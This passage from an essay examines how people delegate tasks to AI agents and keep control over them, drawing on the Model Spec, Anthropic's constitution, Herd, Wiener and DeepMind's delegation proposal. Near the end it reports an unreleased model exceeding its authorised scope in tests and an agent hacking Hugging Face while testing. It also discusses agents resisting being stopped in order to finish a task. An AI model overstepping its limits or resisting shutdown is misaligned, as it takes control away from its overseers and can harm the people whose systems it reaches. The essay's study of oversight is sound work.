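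None of the studies above compared how well the same person managed people and agents. Mollick's executive MBA students built startups in four days, which is suggestive, but he had no comparison group. Some of a manager's skills should carry over, especially explaining a goal to someone who lacks the background and spotting weak work. Others won't be much use, because agents don't need encouragement or a career path. Managers also usually hand work to people who know the organisation and will ask a colleague when something is unclear. A good manager who relies on that may write poor instructions for an agent.

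### Whether people can learn to delegate

In the robotics trial, developers' code was worse with the agent than without it on the first day. By the second, the gap had narrowed for code quality and readability but mostly remained for whether the software worked. The researchers expect developers to improve with training and experience, but two days is too short to tell how much.

Users may have gained more from better models than from practice. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The developers' gains declined and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. If they had been learning to use the tool better, their gains should have grown steadily. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change in that period, showed no such rise. METR's first trial also found no clear gain from early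 practice with Cursor. Still, improvements in the models could have hidden some learning.

Anthropic's figures suggest that learning about the subject may be more useful than learning about the agent. A novice who reaches an intermediate understanding of the problem gets most of an expert's advantage. A clinic manager, for example, might gain more from a week at the front desk than from a course on prompts.

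Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends that teams document how their code works and why they made past decisions, pair junior developers with senior ones, and teach people to plan before asking for code. These suggestions are sensible, and documentation also helps the agent directly. But none of the studies above tested them by training some people and not others, so it is hard to know whether planning first makes developers better at delegating or whether good developers just plan more.

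### Learning to split work by doing it

Many people learn to break a goal into tasks by first doing tasks that someone else chose. The clinic manager was likely to overlook the missing check on phone numbers because she had never sent the reminders herself. If an agent sends every reminder, nobody at the clinic will get that experience, and the next manager will be no better at noticing that the check is missing.

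*Borrowed expertise* raises the concern that AI may deprive a whole generation of the conditions for building expertise. *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (Fan, 2026) makes a related argument about education. When earlier technologies displaced workers, societies taught people to do what the machines couldn't. Generative AI may break this cycle because it already performs at the top of the skill range that education reaches. Fan distinguishes the stock of skill people already have from the flow of new skill.

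When fewer people become experts each year, the effect on the total takes a long time to show. Suppose a profession has 30,000 experts, and each year 1,000 retire and 1,000 juniors become experts. If agents take over the work juniors learn from and only 500 become experts each year, the profession would still have 25,000 experts after ten years, but 15,000 after thirty. The remaining experts, each directing many agents, might produce more than ever, so a study of productivity in the first few years would measure the gain but not the later loss of experts.

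Some evidence suggests that AI is changing how juniors work, but it is thin and mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts have less contact with senior partners now that AI does tasks the juniors used to help with. They also cite a 2022 survey of lawyers who handle mergers, which found that AI had taken over routine document review and junior lawyers had moved on to legal analysis and dealing with clients. Junior lawyers may learn more from that work than from months of reading contracts, or they may not learn what an ordinary contract looks like.

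Agents could also speed up learning. A beginner who sees five finished versions of a project in a week has more chances to learn which way of splitting it works than someone who builds one version in a year. The beginner can also ask the agent why it chose its plan, but may miss the experience of dealing with the plan's consequences. A programmer learns why Parnas's second design is better by having to change the first one two years later. A beginner who hands that change to an agent may never notice how many modules it touched.

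Juniors could keep some of this experience by writing their own plan before they read the agent's, or by doing a share of the tasks by hand. Either would make them slower today. An employer that pays for this practice may lose the benefit, because a junior who becomes good at splitting work can move to another firm. Firms will therefore tend to provide less practice than the profession needs, even if every manager agrees that it should be provided.

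## The effort of specifying as the price of human control

Some writers on AI safety worry that people who stop defining tasks for AI agents may lose control over what the agents do, as well as the skill of defining tasks. They regard the specification cost as something like a building inspection, which takes time and money but makes the house safer.

The effort of scoped delegation benefits the clinic manager in several ways. She has to examine her intention before the agent acts, and may realise while writing "fewer missed appointments" that her real goal is to have more patients treated. She limits the consequences, since an agent that may only send reminders can't overbook the doctor. She stays answerable, because a patient who objects to a text can complain to the person who ordered it. She can also stop the work between tasks, perhaps after reading the first ten texts.

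Human control doesn't depend entirely on a detailed specification. Software permissions can limit what an agent does, and scheduled pauses would let a user stop a job she had barely described. Some control does require her to work out what she wants, but she could do part of that by correcting an agent's draft.

### From Wiener to instruction-following

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow. People who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with, he argued, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. He also described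 a machine that plans a war by playing a war game whose rules don't match what the country wants, and wins on points even though the country doesn't survive.

Wiener warned that we should be sure of the purpose we give a machine if we cannot interfere once it starts. Careful specification and the power to interrupt can therefore partly replace each other. The sorcerer's apprentice would have been safe with either a better order or the spell that stops the broom. Scoped delegation gives a principal some of both. But agents are harder to interrupt because they act quickly, and one could send 400 texts before its manager opens the first.

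Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, makes a modern version of the argument in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). He expects developers to make following instructions the central goal of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which could learn and reason about anything a person can. He thinks this is safer than giving them human values to pursue on their own, because nobody knows how to state those values precisely enough, whereas people who give instructions can decide what they want as they go and can order the system to stop. He still thinks pausing development would probably be wiser.

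Herd calls his version "do what I mean and check", and compares it to a good employee. When first asked to prepare some reports, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. When asked to set up a European division, they consult the boss before committing any money, even if they are sure of their plan, because each plan opens and closes different opportunities. Herd estimates that language models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. Checking matters because, at 90%, someone who gives twenty instructions a day would be misunderstood about twice a day.

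The employee in this example does most of the specifying. The boss says a few words, then reads the employee's account of the job and agrees or objects. Under Herd's proposal, the principal therefore still makes the decision but doesn't have to write everything down.

### How much autonomy is too much

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risks to people. They sort systems by who controls what:

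| Kind of system | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | How each function works | When to use it |
| Tool call | Which functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything, including writing and running new code |

They object only to the last kind, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, so how strongly the objection applies to them depends on their constraints. An agent working in a sealed-off copy of a project is more constrained than one with free use of a company's servers.

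Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys and news articles, then reasoned about how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy and safety. For example, a mistake that would only mislead a chatbot's reader could lead an agent to pick the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong actions. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

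Mitchell and colleagues accept multi-step agents as semi-autonomous. With these agents, people decide only which functions exist, and the agent breaks the goal into steps itself. Their argument is therefore a reason to limit what an agent can do, but not a reason for the principal to break down the goal.

### What developers tell their models about scope

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it (OpenAI, 2025). To prevent this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI also ranks the sources of instructions, with its own fixed rules first, then the developer who built the application, then the user. Text that an agent finds in a file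 or on a web page has no authority by default, so it can't widen the task.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects by favouring reversible actions, doing nothing out of proportion to the goal and avoiding bad surprises. They have to balance this against finishing the job quickly and well, and OpenAI acknowledges that no mechanical rule can determine the right balance.

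On 29 October OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. In one example, reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping somebody compare job offers may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows that it has done so and lets them correct it. The user then doesn't have to state the preference again.

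Infobae also reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. In the 2025 version, users and developers could override user-level principles only explicitly. If that still holds, a model shouldn't take a hurried message as permission to be careless, but a user can ask for less caution.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case might arise at the clinic if an agent finds that 40 phone numbers are out of date and could get the new ones from a hospital database it happens to be able to open. The manager wants those patients to get their reminders, but she never mentioned the database.

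Anthropic publishes a similar document, called a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to stay within what their principals have asked for and authorised. Because waiting for an answer during a long task wastes time, it wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as by making choices that are easy to reverse. It considers pausing most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. These guidelines are general, so a principal who always wants to be asked before a certain kind of action should say so.

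In February, three Google DeepMind researchers proposed a stricter approach in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Their distinction between "atomic execution" and open-ended delegation is much the same as the one between scoped delegation and an open-ended mandate. Under their principle of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator assigns a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified.

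This suits a reminder system, because a test can confirm that each text went to the right number, but not work that depends on taste. A logo is no easier to judge if one agent draws the letters and another picks the colours, and the researchers accept that such tasks typically need a person to give repeated feedback. The framework is only a proposal, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents hire each other.

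### Who fills the gaps

However much effort a principal makes, the specification will omit something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the objective that designers give an AI system to a contract. Contracts between people are always incomplete, partly because of the effort of thinking and writing described earlier, and partly because a court can't verify everything the parties care about. Designers who write objectives for AI face much the same limits.

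One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the quickest path and the designer never thought of vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because the worker knows that people disapprove of breaking things and that the employer could hold them responsible. The contract works because law and custom supply the terms it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a comparable ability to recognise what a community treats as wrong and weigh it against the reward, even when the objective doesn't mention it.

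Language models get some of this ability from human writing, and most would now advise walking around the vase. They get more from developers' rules. OpenAI describes its defaults as the model's best guess when the user hasn't stated a preference, so people don't have to write full instructions every time. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to interpret it.

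A court that interprets a contract is independent of both parties. But when an agent interprets a vague instruction, nobody else rules on the meaning before it acts, and the agent relies on defaults that its developer chose. A principal who leaves a gap therefore leaves part of the decision to the developer, which is a good reason to specify the points where the principal's wishes differ from the defaults. It also means that nobody controls an agent through the text alone, since even a careful specification depends on terms that somebody else supplied. OpenAI expects this to remain true of better models, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

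### When the instructions are wrong

Scoped delegation gives little protection to someone who asks for the wrong thing. As in the earlier example, an agent told to reduce the number of appointments marked "missed" may do so without getting many more patients treated. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd acknowledges that instructions may be foolish, accidentally catastrophic or malicious, and that the danger grows as more people control powerful systems.

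Specifying small tasks helps with some mistakes, because the principal can notice a bad result before the next task starts, but it helps less when every task succeeds and the goal itself is wrong. Narrow tasks also protect the principal better than they protect other people. One reader of Herd's post argued that developers can't list every way a request might harm others, so AI systems will have to understand human values and weigh the consequences themselves. Herd replied that he had imagined a system for reporting and reviewing questionable requests, and that developers might well combine instructions with values.

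Herd also describes how obedience could undermine control. An agent whose only goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist being stopped, because stopping prevents it from finishing. He suggests standing instructions that rank above the current task, with shutting down when told to first and staying open to new instructions second. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, though current models already prioritise several goals fairly well.

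### When people stop paying attention

A person can also specify and approve tasks without exercising much control. Tired people write vaguely and accept what they see, and the right to decide is of little use without the knowledge to exercise it. The DeepMind researchers warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests for approval stop examining them. They also warn against making somebody a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a bad outcome without having had real control over it. If that happens to the clinic manager, holding her answerable protects the company that sold the agent more than it protects the patients.

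One proposal is to let routine actions go ahead without interruption and require the person to give a reason or step in only when an action is uncertain or unexpected. Suppose a manager has half an hour a day for approvals. She can spend 30 seconds on each of 60 requests, or six minutes on each of five. The approach depends on the software picking the right five.

The researchers also suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, so that they keep the skills they need for difficult cases. Keeping control would then require giving up some efficiency as well as putting effort into specifying tasks.

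### Who can afford to specify

The work of specifying tasks falls hardest on the people least able to do it. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, novices succeeded less often than people who directed the agent precisely. The DeepMind researchers have a similar worry that if thorough verification is expensive, safety may become a "luxury good", and people with less money will rely on agents whose work nobody has properly checked.

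How easily an organization can specify tasks for AI agents depends on its size as well as its money. Suppose it takes ten hours to write a good set of standing rules. A hospital that delegates 500 tasks spends 1.2 minutes per task on the rules, while a small clinic with 20 tasks spends 30 minutes.

Handing over an open-ended goal would not necessarily remove this disadvantage, because somebody who can't specify a task well will often find it hard to tell whether an agent chose the right tasks. Such people would benefit more from good defaults and from safeguards that somebody else pays for. The DeepMind researchers propose a minimum level of reliability for every user, and mandatory checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions and handling health data. Small clinics could also share one set of rules for whatever doesn't depend on local circumstances.

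### Cheaper ways to keep control

A principal can often state limits instead of steps. For example, a manager who doesn't know how to build a reminder system can specify that the agent may read tomorrow's appointments and phone numbers, may send each patient at most one text, and may not mention the reason for the visit. The agent can then work out the steps within those limits, which removes much of the decomposition while limiting the consequences. The manager still has to decide whether reminders are a good idea.

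Listing what an agent may do is usually safer than listing what it may not. Suppose a clinic's systems allow 40 kinds of action and a job needs six. If the manager forgets one item in ten, a list of permitted actions will omit an average of 0.6 needed actions, and the agent will be delayed while it asks for permission. A list of the 34 forbidden actions will omit an average of 3.4, and the agent will be free to take those actions, which may cause harm that nobody notices.

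Software can enforce such limits, so they don't depend on the agent interpreting a sentence correctly. The DeepMind researchers suggest permissions that cover only particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, and that expire when the task ends. An agent that passes work to another should pass on only the access the smaller job requires. Setting up permissions also takes skill and time, but an organisation can reuse them.

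Written rules can be reused too. A rule such as "Never send a patient's medical details by text" applies to reminders, invoices and every later task that involves messages. The rules need occasional review, because an old restriction can block a job that the principal would now allow.

The principal should also spend more effort on actions that are harder to undo. Suppose a job involves 200 actions, of which ten are irreversible, and checking one takes a minute. Checking them all takes 200 minutes. If the principal checks only the ten, and 2% of the other 190 go wrong and take five minutes each to undo, the total averages 29 minutes. This assumes that somebody notices the mistakes while they can still be undone. Small reversible actions can also add up to something permanent, for instance when an agent cancels an appointment and another patient takes the slot.

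The DeepMind researchers apply the same idea to permission and recovery. Agents could have standing permission for routine, reversible work but would need fresh approval for a high-stakes action. The system can retry a reversible task that fails, but if a critical, irreversible task fails, it should stop the work or refer the failure to a person. Short, unimportant tasks can skip these procedures, since the overhead could outweigh the tasks' value.

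They would also give an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. The record has to come from similar work, because an agent could earn a high reputation by taking only easy tasks. A year of correct reminders is weak evidence that the clinic should let the agent overbook the doctor.

### Whether agents stay within a stated scope

All of these methods assume that agents respect the limits people set, and a recent case gives reason to doubt it. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that greater capability doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to its limits, and that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to delay a product. Because the model was unreleased, the case is little evidence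 of how often the agents people already use exceed their instructions.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. The agent was pursuing a goal that people had assigned, so defining its goal was not enough to contain it. Software limits should be harder to cross than written ones, but they may also fail against an agent that is good at hacking. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models fall short of the new Model Spec and said it was looking for better training methods.

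Even rare failures add up when people delegate a lot. If an agent exceeds its scope in one task in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a company that delegates 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one breach. Herd writes that one failure in a thousand is intuitively far too many for safe alignment, though an agent with internal checks might tolerate more. The harm from a breach also depends on what the agent can access. A clinic's agent that can only send texts might send an awkward message, while an agent that can reach a company's main database could lose the data.

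These failures weaken the claim that a narrow specification keeps an agent under control, but the specification is still useful. Without a stated limit, it is hard to tell whether an agent has gone too far or used its judgement. OpenAI could find that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised scope only because somebody had set that scope.
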